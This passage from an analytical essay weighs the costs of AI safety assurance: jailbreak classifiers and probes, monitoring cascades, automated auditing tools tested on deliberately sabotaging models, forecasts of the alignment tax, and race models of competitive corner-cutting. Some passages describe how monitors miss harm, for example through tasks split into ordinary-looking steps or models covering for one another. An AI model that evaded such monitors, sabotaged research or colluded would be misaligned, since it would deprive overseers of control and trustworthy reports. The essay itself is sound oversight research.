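Keeping two kinds of detector was worthwhile because they make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors' scores on the same jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other. As in the bowel-screening arithmetic, a second check was worth more if it was of a different kind. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it cost less.

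Anthropic kept some safeguards that the new system might have made less necessary. Claude was still trained to refuse dangerous requests, and people still had to red-team each version. The 1% covers only computing, not the red-teamers, their prizes or the researchers' salaries. Those costs recur whenever Anthropic redesigns the system, but they don't grow with every conversation.

### Spending heavily on a few dangerous actions

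A developer could also reserve a very expensive check for actions that could cause a catastrophe, such as changing the code that trains the next model. Most of what an AI agent does, such as correcting a spreadsheet, carries no such risk, so the developer would rarely need the check. The developer might have a slower, thoroughly vetted model carry out only the risky actions, with several monitors watching and a person approving the result.

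Suppose this treatment costs 100 times as much as an ordinary action, and one action in 1,000 needs it. Then 1,000 actions cost as much as 1,099 ordinary ones (999 plus 100), an overhead of about 10%. If one action in 100 needs the treatment, the overhead is 99%.

The proposal therefore depends on selecting the right actions, and ordinary classifiers are not precise enough. Suppose 1,000 out of a million actions are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also wrongly selects 1% of the harmless ones. It selects 950 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones, which raises the overhead to about 108%. To keep the overhead near 10%, the classifier could wrongly select only about one in 20,000 harmless actions. Even then, it would miss 50 dangerous actions, which would receive ordinary treatment.

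Companies can avoid some of this problem by deciding in advance where dangerous actions can happen. A firm gives a few employees access to its bank account and makes everyone else ask them, so it doesn't have to watch the whole staff to guess who is about to move money. An AI developer could similarly let only its vetted agents start training runs or change security settings. This works for dangers that require a particular permission, but it is less useful when the danger is information, such as advice on making a pathogen, or when an agent divides a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary.

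### Automated auditors

Automation can also save researchers' time. To test how a model behaves in an unusual situation, a researcher used to build the simulated setting, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that does all four. The researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the user and simulates the tools, and another scores the conversation. Anthropic says testing an idea now takes only minutes of hands-on work, though it gives no comparison of total costs.

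In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an audit Petri can automate. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 scenarios. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to classify them, and got all five right.

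Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but the worst ones had little effect on averages over thousands. The researcher found the other two by reading transcripts with high scores. Petri therefore worked well as the first stage of a cascade, but not as a replacement for the whole audit. It still saved a lot of labour, because reading every transcript at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours. A model that concealed its sabotage would probably need more human attention.

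Anthropic's second tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to create evaluations of four behaviours and run them on 16 models in only a few days. Its judge model agreed closely with human ratings of 40 transcripts, especially on clear cases. Bloom replaces much of the work of writing an evaluation but does not replace Petri. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure it.

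Automation can also make it cheap to audit the tests themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that having an AI agent examine test tasks cost an average of about $0.60 per task. Auditing a 500-task test would cost $200–400, and many agent tests cost far more than that to run.

### Sharing results

Research on designing neural networks offers an early example of how reusing results saves computation. The builders of NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 years of processor time to train many designs and record how well each performed, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Other researchers could then look up a result instead of using one to 100 or more processor-hours to produce it.

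*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared collection of language model evaluations, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. The paper estimates that running everything again would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and calls this conservative because it leaves out repeated runs and the extra expense of testing agents. The collection saves money only when someone uses one of its results instead of paying for a new run. Nobody would have rerun most of these tests, so the estimate is not a measure of money saved.

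Many of the results are hard to reuse. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a well-known test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. To tell whether two scores are comparable, a reader needs to know how each evaluator ran the model, but 98% of the entries don't record which service or software ran it. A safety team deciding whether to release a model would have good reason to repeat a test if it doesn't know the settings. There are also no results to look up for a model that has just finished training, which is when a developer most needs them.

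Sharing the tools avoids that problem, because every developer can run them on its own new models. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that outsiders will trust Petri's results. AISI already uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Each organisation still pays to run its own audits but does not have to build the software.

### Whether cheaper checks lead to more checking

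There are signs that AI developers are using cheaper checks more widely, as happened with keyhole surgery. Petri came with 111 scenarios. Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, and by then Anthropic's own audits were using about 700. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated Bloom by generating 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in all. Few teams would have written and graded that many by hand.

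The tools were meant to produce some of this growth. Anthropic says it built Petri because people could no longer test the range of behaviours that newer models show. Audits would probably have grown without Petri, though more slowly, so the extra coverage shouldn't all be attributed to the lower cost.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives an example from outside AI safety of how far coverage might grow. It considers a company that checks the quality of its AI telephone conversations. Having three people rate 100 conversations a week takes about 35 hours, while AI judges would cost a few dollars. It proposes checking 1,000 conversations a week instead, because the "throughput unlock matters more than the dollar saving". If people still spot-check a tenth of them, they will review 100 a week, as many as before.

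*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar estimate for financial auditing. Three auditors now review 500 customer statements each quarter, about 0.5% of the total, at roughly $64 per statement. Software would check every statement for three to five cents each, and the yearly bill would still fall by more than 94%. The bill would fall because the cost per statement drops more than a thousandfold, while checking every statement increases the number checked only 200-fold. Both papers describe plans, and neither reports what a company later spent.

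Anthropic's first classifiers already checked all the relevant traffic, so the company could expand coverage by looking for more dangers but not by checking more conversations. It could run about 28 separate systems like the final one with the extra computing that the first generation used. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for hacking and biology. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a third category covers help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic said it added the hacking and biology classifiers because the model was more capable in those areas, not because classifiers needed less computing. But it might have hesitated to guard against several dangers if each had required 24% extra computing.

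By contrast, the burden of wrongly blocked requests grew. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider margin of safety, so a request has to look very clearly harmless to get through. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, which thezvi suggests happened about 5% of the time. That is 100 times the earlier refusal rate of 0.05%, though the figures aren't directly comparable, because these users still got an answer and the classifiers covered more subjects. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking, although the company expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Better classifiers make fewer interruptions possible, but Anthropic has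 reason to accept more of them as its models become more capable.

OpenAI's cascade for monitoring agents still costs about 20% as much as the inference it monitors. Following an agent through a long session is harder than recognising a question about weapons, so Anthropic's 1% cost may not be achievable for every kind of monitor.

No developer has published its total assurance spending before and after such a saving, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money went into further checks. Anthropic's saving is also hard to repeat, because a check that has already fallen from 24% of computing to 1% can save at most one more point. Suppose a developer spends $24 million a year on classifiers and $76 million on audits, expert red-teaming and evaluations. Cutting the classifiers' cost to $1 million lowers the total from $100 million to $77 million. If the other costs then grow by 10% a year,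 the total passes $100 million again within three years.

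## What accumulation implies for forecasts of the alignment tax

Researchers disagree about whether the alignment tax will fall as methods mature, stay a small fixed share of spending, or rise as models become more capable. Adding checks raises only the assurance part of the tax. Suppose that training a model to behave well takes 7% of a developer's spending and assurance takes 3%. If better methods cut the training share to 3% while added checks double the assurance share to 6%, the total tax falls from 10% to 9%.

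### Falling, fixed or rising

Arguments that the alignment tax will fall mostly concern lost performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes research in which alignment training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but didn't harm larger ones. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a similar pattern mathematically. Young treats safety and capability as directions in the space of numbers that a model computes with. A small model must fit many directions into few dimensions, so they interfere with one another. Other things being equal, doubling the number of dimensions halves the part of the tax caused by this interference. The rest comes from the structure of the data and remains at any size, perhaps because the same facts about viruses help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. If a model loses 4% of its performance to interference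 and 3% to the data, doubling its dimensions lowers the total from 7% to 5%, but further growth can't lower it below 3%.

Some safety methods add little to the alignment tax because they fit into work that developers already do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data that a model first learns from, which improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities and needed no new algorithms. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if its tax is low. This preference would hold the total tax down, but it would also keep out methods that work better and have a higher tax, so the total may end up lower than safety requires.

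The fixed shares proposed for AI safety are mostly pledges and recommendations, not predictions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan, an economist, models a developer that normally gives safety research a constant 5% of its computing. In the model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. But when the computing for extra safety research is taken from customers, it is better to do much of the research early, because knowledge gained then reduces the danger for longer.

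Others expect the need to grow with capability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. It calls for ways to put much more computing into honesty, monitoring and the alignment of large groups of agents. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers give safety 25% of their computing by the time a model reaches 205 on ECI, Epoch AI's index of model ability, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on the index.

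ptd bases the 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs, so it is not an estimate of what AI safety will need. The proposal also assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. A model at 205 would then be about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified.

Young's result and ptd's proposal are compatible, because Young measures lost performance and ptd proposes a budget. Few researchers have tried to forecast the whole tax. Most of the figures published in 2026 are recommendations, or estimates of how much a particular policy would slow AI down.

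### Safety tax functions

A safety tax can also rise and then fall. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, proposes asking how much safety a technology needs at each level of power. Some problems need to be solved only once. Builders who know how to make fire-resistant materials, for example, can use them in much larger buildings. Other problems continue, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Many are a mixture, with one large problem to solve and a small permanent cost.

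Cotton-Barratt compares safety with capability by measuring both in the money or labour needed to reach a given level. The safety tax is the required investment in safety divided by the investment in capability. These invented figures are for one technology as it matures.

| Stage | Total invested in capability | Total safety investment needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% |
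| Middle | $100 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| Mature | $1,000 billion | $50 billion | 5% |

Developers who always spent 10% as much on safety as on capability would have invested $10 billion in safety by the middle stage, half of what they needed. By the mature stage they would have invested $100 billion, twice what they needed. Their spending would look generous on average over the technology's life, but it would have been too low at the middle stage, when the danger was greatest. The required safety investment keeps growing after that stage, but more slowly than investment in capability.

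Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak partway through a technology's development, because a weak technology needs little protection and a mature one needs only the measures that researchers have already worked out. In between, developers have to pay for both the measures and the research to discover them. There could be several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work early. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers manage to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains afterwards.

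*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) places the peak in AI's safety tax where systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than people. Cotton-Barratt thinks a system about as intelligent as people poses little risk to humanity's survival, because it would struggle to build up its own power or run a secret research laboratory. By the time systems are far more intelligent than people, researchers should know much more about aligning them and might be able to build minds that need little supervision.

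The middle period is also when AI is most likely to automate capability research much faster than safety research. A capability researcher can often tell from a score whether an experiment worked, so the work is easier to automate. Safety research may require judgement about which directions are safe, and it is harder to design good scores for that. If automation lets each dollar buy more capability research but doesn't speed up safety research, developers have to move money towards safety for it to keep pace with capabilities.

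AI research has become far more automated since Cotton-Barratt wrote. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This total doesn't show whether capability work is pulling ahead of safety work, on which Cotton-Barratt's argument depends. He says he is not very confident about where the peak lies. He also considers only threats to humanity's survival. Developers run many of their checks to prevent smaller harms, and spending on those checks could peak at another time.

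If he is right, a developer's assurance share could rise for years and then fall. A forecaster with data from only the rising years could not tell whether the share would ever fall.

### Why one overhead figure is a poor basis for a forecast

The best-known overhead figures, OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's roughly 1%, each cover one safety layer at one point in time and exclude staff, evaluations and delay. Anthropic's classifiers added nearly 24% about a year before the 1% figure, so a forecast that projected the earlier figure forward would have been far too high.

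Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its use of computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week could easily be unusual, for example if a large training run had just started or finished.

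The 6% is a share of the computing Anthropic uses for research and development. If that were 70% of all its computing, the same safety work would be 4.2% of the total. The figure also doesn't measure assurance alone, because safety research includes work on making models behave better as well as on checking them. IT之家 reports Anthropic as saying that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so its share of computing doesn't show its share of the company's whole effort.

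The share of computing promised to safety can shrink while a developer keeps its promise. OpenAI's 20% pledge covered the computing it had secured by 2023. If its computing later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

### An invented share after five years

The growth formula projects assurance costs from assumptions about layers, unit cost and coverage. A developer that spends $50 million of a $1 billion budget on checks has an assurance share of 5%. If each year it has 20% more layers, each check costs 10% less to run, and coverage grows by 80%, its assurance cost grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.944 a year and reaches about $1.4 billion after five years.

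Whether that is a heavy burden depends on how fast total AI spending grows. At 50% a year, total spending reaches $7.6 billion and assurance takes about 18% of it; at 150% a year, total spending reaches about $98 billion and assurance takes 1.4%. The share stays at 5% only if total spending also grows by 94% a year.

| Year | Spending grows 50%, coverage 80% | Spending grows 150%, coverage 80% | Coverage grows as fast as spending |
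|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 1.4% | 7.3% |

The fall to 1.4% is less reassuring if the developer's activity grows as fast as its spending, by 150% a year, because coverage grows by only 80% a year. After five years, the fraction of activity the developer checks would be only about a fifth of what it was at the start. The rise to 18% involves a 2.5-fold increase in the checked fraction, which is possible only if the developer starts by checking no more than 40% of its activity.

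In the last column, coverage grows at the same rate as spending, which avoids both problems. The share still compounds, but much more slowly. It rises by 8% a year, however fast spending grows, and reaches 7.3%.

With coverage tied to spending in this way, the share depends heavily on unit cost. If unit cost falls by 30% a year instead of 10%, the share drops to 2.1% after five years. If it rises by 10% a year, the share reaches 20%. The growth in layers matters less. A developer that starts with 10 layers and adds two a year, instead of increasing the number by 20% a year, has 20 layers after five years and a share of 5.9%.

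### Which inputs have evidence

The evidence is strongest for total spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole. They can't do so indefinitely, because once they hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend more on how many chips manufacturers can make. If assurance cost kept growing at its old rate after that slowdown, its share of total spending could start to rise even if safety policy didn't change. But if computing grew more slowly, the activity to be checked probably would too.

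There is good evidence that unit costs have moved in both directions. Classifiers have become much cheaper, while up-to-date tests of frontier agents have become more expensive. The newsletter The Signal reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one version of its GPT-5.6 model, by 80% three weeks after launch. That lowers costs for anyone who runs a monitor on Luna, but not for an evaluator who has to test a new flagship. A 10% annual fall in the cost of the average check is a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each kind of check.

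Anthropic's real-time monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A separate system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. These numbers show how widely Anthropic checks its agents, but one month's figures don't give a growth rate.

The 20% growth in layers is also a guess, because developers don't publish complete lists of their checks. The initial 5% is invented.

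Any low forecast of unit cost also assumes that developers can keep using AI to check AI. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, they can do so now because models don't show very significant scheming or collusion. If models began to cover for one another, an automated monitor would cost as little as before but would no longer work as a check, and people would have to read far more than 50 transcripts a week.

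### What a residual method for AI would need

An analyst could apply the residual method from health economics to assurance by taking the growth in its total cost and subtracting the effects of wider coverage and changing prices. The remainder would roughly measure the effect of added layers and more thorough checking.

In the projection, assurance cost grows by 94% a year. Dividing 1.94 by 1.8 for coverage growth and by 0.9 for a 10% fall in prices gives the correct growth in layers, 20%. An analyst who wrongly believes that prices fell by 30% would divide by 0.7 instead of 0.9 and estimate that layers grew by 54%, mistaking an error in the price index for a rapid accumulation of checks.

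For such a calculation, developers would have to publish several figures every year:

- spending on assurance, with computing, staff and outside assessors listed separately
- total spending on developing and running AI, on the same accounting basis
- how much activity they checked, and how much there was
- the cost of running an unchanged set of checks, so that analysts could measure prices
- the checks they added and the checks they retired

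Current accounts of AI spending fall far short of this. Epoch AI divides three AI companies' spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate line for safety. For Anthropic, one of the three, it cannot separate out staff costs. There are also only a few frontier developers, with short records, whereas analysts of medicine could compare 20 countries over about 50 years.

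Computing would be the easiest part to publish. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research in a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) also argues for the audited reports on computing that Dean and Larsen propose. To prepare them, a company would log the purpose and size of every job. It would also publish an estimated error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capability.

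These disclosures would still split assurance across several categories. Misuse classifiers have their own category, but evaluations count as internal use of models, and safety research is grouped with other work that doesn't advance capability. Dean and Larsen also classify any job that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it improves safety too. The safety figures could therefore omit an evaluation whose results also help to train a better model. An analyst would need different categories to measure the costs of assurance.

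In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company moves computing power away from capability research. The share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to 51%, and the share used to run misuse classifiers rises from 4% to 11%. Because the two shares grow roughly in proportion, most of the increase in classifier computing comes from wider coverage rather than new checks.

Outsiders with good access may still be unable to publish what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A yearly total for assurance would probably help competitors much less than those details would.

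### Delay and lost performance

Even a complete account of computing costs could leave out the largest costs, such as revenue lost to delay. A developer might spend $100 million a year on checks, including five weeks of tests before it releases a new model. If the new model would earn $20 million a week more than the old one, the wait costs another $100 million. Doing the same tests in one week would save $80 million, while halving the price of every check would save $50 million.

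As development speeds up, a delay of the same length holds back more progress. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At that rate, a four-week pause holds back as much progress as an eight-week pause did a year earlier. In Gan's model, slower capability research hurts customers by making them wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company could give them once the research was finished. The second loss would be small if the company could not easily turn its research computers over to customers.

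Some proposals involve delays that would far outweigh any computing overhead. Amodei now thinks that developers must slow the growth of capability, as well as invest in risk prevention, so that prevention can keep up. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, monitoring would be a minor part of the tax whether it added 1% or 20% to the computing bill.

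Accounts of assurance costs can also omit lost performance. Developers could let models reason in internal numbers that people can't read, which might use computing power more efficiently than reasoning in words. A developer that avoids this method to keep its monitors working gives up some performance but spends nothing extra on the monitors, so the loss would not appear as an assurance cost. To measure it, someone would have to build the less readable model and compare the two.

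### When a higher tax is worth paying

A rising tax can be worthwhile because the harm it prevents may be much greater. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. Gan assumes that, at normal speed, there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, lowers that chance to 51%. Customers give up services worth about two months of what they would have received on average during the period. If the initial risk is 25%, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14%.

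Gan's results show why someone who takes the danger seriously could accept a high tax. They are based on judgements about the risk, so they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who put the initial risk at a hundredth of Gan's lower figure would expect the same sacrifice to achieve far less.

The value of a delay also depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which he considers a more important advantage than a research lead of a few months.

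A cost forecast leaves out how much risk remains after the money is spent. Two developers could each spend 5% on assurance and catch very different numbers of failures if one repeats versions of the same test and the other runs different kinds of check. Cotton-Barratt draws a set of curves, each showing how much safety investment would keep risk within a given limit as a technology becomes more powerful. When engineers understand a hazard well, the curves are close together, because a little more spending on backups makes a system much safer. He suspects that the curves for AI are far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If so, the remaining risk could be anywhere from small to very large even if a forecast of 5% spending were correct.

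## Whether rising assurance costs push competitors to cut corners

A developer that spends more on checks than its rivals may lose customers and researchers to them. If the loss is large enough, competition will hold down the share of spending that goes to assurance, even if the checks are worth their cost. This argument has four premises, all of which must hold.

### What has to be true for competition to erode safety

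Checks can push developers to cut corners only if they use up something that matters in the race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a company loses more by developing carefully when the first to market gains a lasting advantage. The first company can keep its methods secret, lock in customers and secure scarce computing and staff. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a pessimistic case rather than a forecast. The leading developers seem to think time matters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

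Rivals must also be able to skip the checks, and they largely can. California and the EU now require safety frameworks but leave much of the decision about how long and how deeply to test to developers. Outside testers mostly work by invitation. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that they have to stay on a company's "good side", and he blames this dependence for short testing periods and limited access.

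For rising assurance costs to push competitors to cut corners, customers must be unable to tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one. Askell and colleagues compare these customers to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the software that flies the plane. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that is a bad way to learn about catastrophic ones. Even a costly public act of caution is hard to interpret. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes how Chinese internet users reacted when OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. Some objected that outsiders could not verify the company's red-teaming. Others suspected that developers might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

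The last premise is that much of the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers. This is plausible for a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, whose victims may never have used the model, and less plausible for a failure that journalists can easily trace to one company.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. Competition lowers safety only to the level that these forces support, and they are still weak in AI.

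### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

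In a simple model, two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own. Each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both start at full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance to about 51% but accepts a 1% risk of disaster, which applies only if it wins. Because it wins only about half the time, that risk cancels about half of the one-point gain, so the team still benefits from the cut. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep lowering their safety.

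The two teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where the winner's AI works only half the time. At that level, an extra percentage point in a team's chance of winning raises its chance of building a working AI by half a point, and the added risk lowers it by the same amount. The probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time and so worries less about the risk it takes. Safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

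The risk of disaster rises when each unit of safety lowers a team's score by more. Doubling that loss raises the risk with two teams from 50% to 75%. Less hostility between teams reduces the risk. If each team considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams is 60% instead of 80%.

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates for real companies. The race ends once, with one winner, whereas AI developers release one model after another and can lose customers after an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out the money spent on safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers both pay a fee and move more slowly than unsafe ones. However, the risk in that model falls on the developer that takes it, so the model is a poor guide to harm to outsiders.

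### Whether it helps to know what rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% if each knows the other's. A leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that information can have the opposite effect. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology, and each improvement brings some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop at any time and still earn money from what it has already built. Suppose one more month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm continues when the monthly risk of disaster is 2%, but at 4% it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

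If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. A firm can stop first because it knows its rival will see this and follow. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. When each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both keep going even though they would prefer to stop together.

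The two models concern different kinds of information. A developer has more reason to take risks if it knows a rival is close behind, but it can stop safely if it knows the rival has stopped. This suggests that developers should be more willing to verify one another's safety work than to reveal how capable their unreleased models are. But Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster verification can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

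Statements from people in the industry fit their account. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

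### How much trust a careful developer needs

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a developer more likely to be careful: confidence that others will be careful too, a large benefit when everyone is, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from cutting corners alone, and a bad outcome when everyone cuts corners. An invented example, with numbers for one developer's payoffs, shows how they combine.

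| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 8 | 5 |

The developer does better by being careful if it is sure its rival will be careful (10 against 8), and by cutting corners if it is sure its rival will cut them (5 against 2). If it is unsure, it does better on average by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful.

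Now suppose that more expensive assurance lowers both payoffs in the top row by 1. The developer then needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice. If the payoffs fall by 2, being careful never gives the developer a higher payoff than cutting corners, however much it trusts its rival. Yet two careful developers would still get 8 each, compared with 5 each if both cut corners. Rising costs can therefore end cooperation long before the checks stop being worthwhile for the developers as a group.

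The example also shows why cheaper checks matter. If the original cost of assurance fell by 1, the required confidence would drop from 60% to 40%.

### Costs that put one developer behind another

A cost affects competition only if it falls more heavily on some developers than on others. Suppose a set of evaluations costs $20 million per model. That is 0.1% of the annual budget of a developer that spends $20 billion, and 10% for one that spends $200 million. Fixed costs like this give small developers the strongest reason to skip checks or leave the market. By contrast, if monitoring adds 20% to the computing being monitored, that percentage is the same for both developers.

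If fixed costs drive out small developers, the race has fewer competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%. But the developers that leave could be the more careful ones, and the survivors would have more power over customers and governments.

Delay puts a developer behind only if its rivals don't wait too. A company with a three-month lead loses nearly half of it if it alone waits six weeks. If a law makes every developer wait six weeks, the company keeps its whole lead, and the delay mainly hurts customers, who get better models later. The law wouldn't slow developers in countries that don't adopt it.

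Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposes a law that would keep a significantly more capable model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is waiting only 14 days by itself. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

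Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic may have chosen such a short period because it feared losing ground to rivals that didn't wait. It may also have wanted to start with a cautious trial, and Amodei says the period may grow.

### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. In July 2026, testers told Axios about similar cuts in testing time, with some getting days instead of weeks.

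These reports are the most direct evidence of corner-cutting, but tests may be shorter for other reasons. Automation saves time, and some testing has moved to earlier stages. Developers also release models more often. A developer that used to test a yearly release for 12 weeks might now test each monthly release for a week and a half, which adds up to 18 weeks a year. Whatever the reason, an outside tester who needs several weeks to understand a new model and gets four days still has too little time.

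Developers have also planned for rivals that are less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2024 policy, reasoning that its own models would add little to the total danger in that situation.

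Such a clause is evidence that a company expects competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that the company has given in to any. It might even encourage caution, because a developer that can loosen its safeguards later loses less by starting with strict ones. But if every developer has such a clause, one careless release could lead the others to loosen their safeguards too.

### Fewer checks or shorter ones

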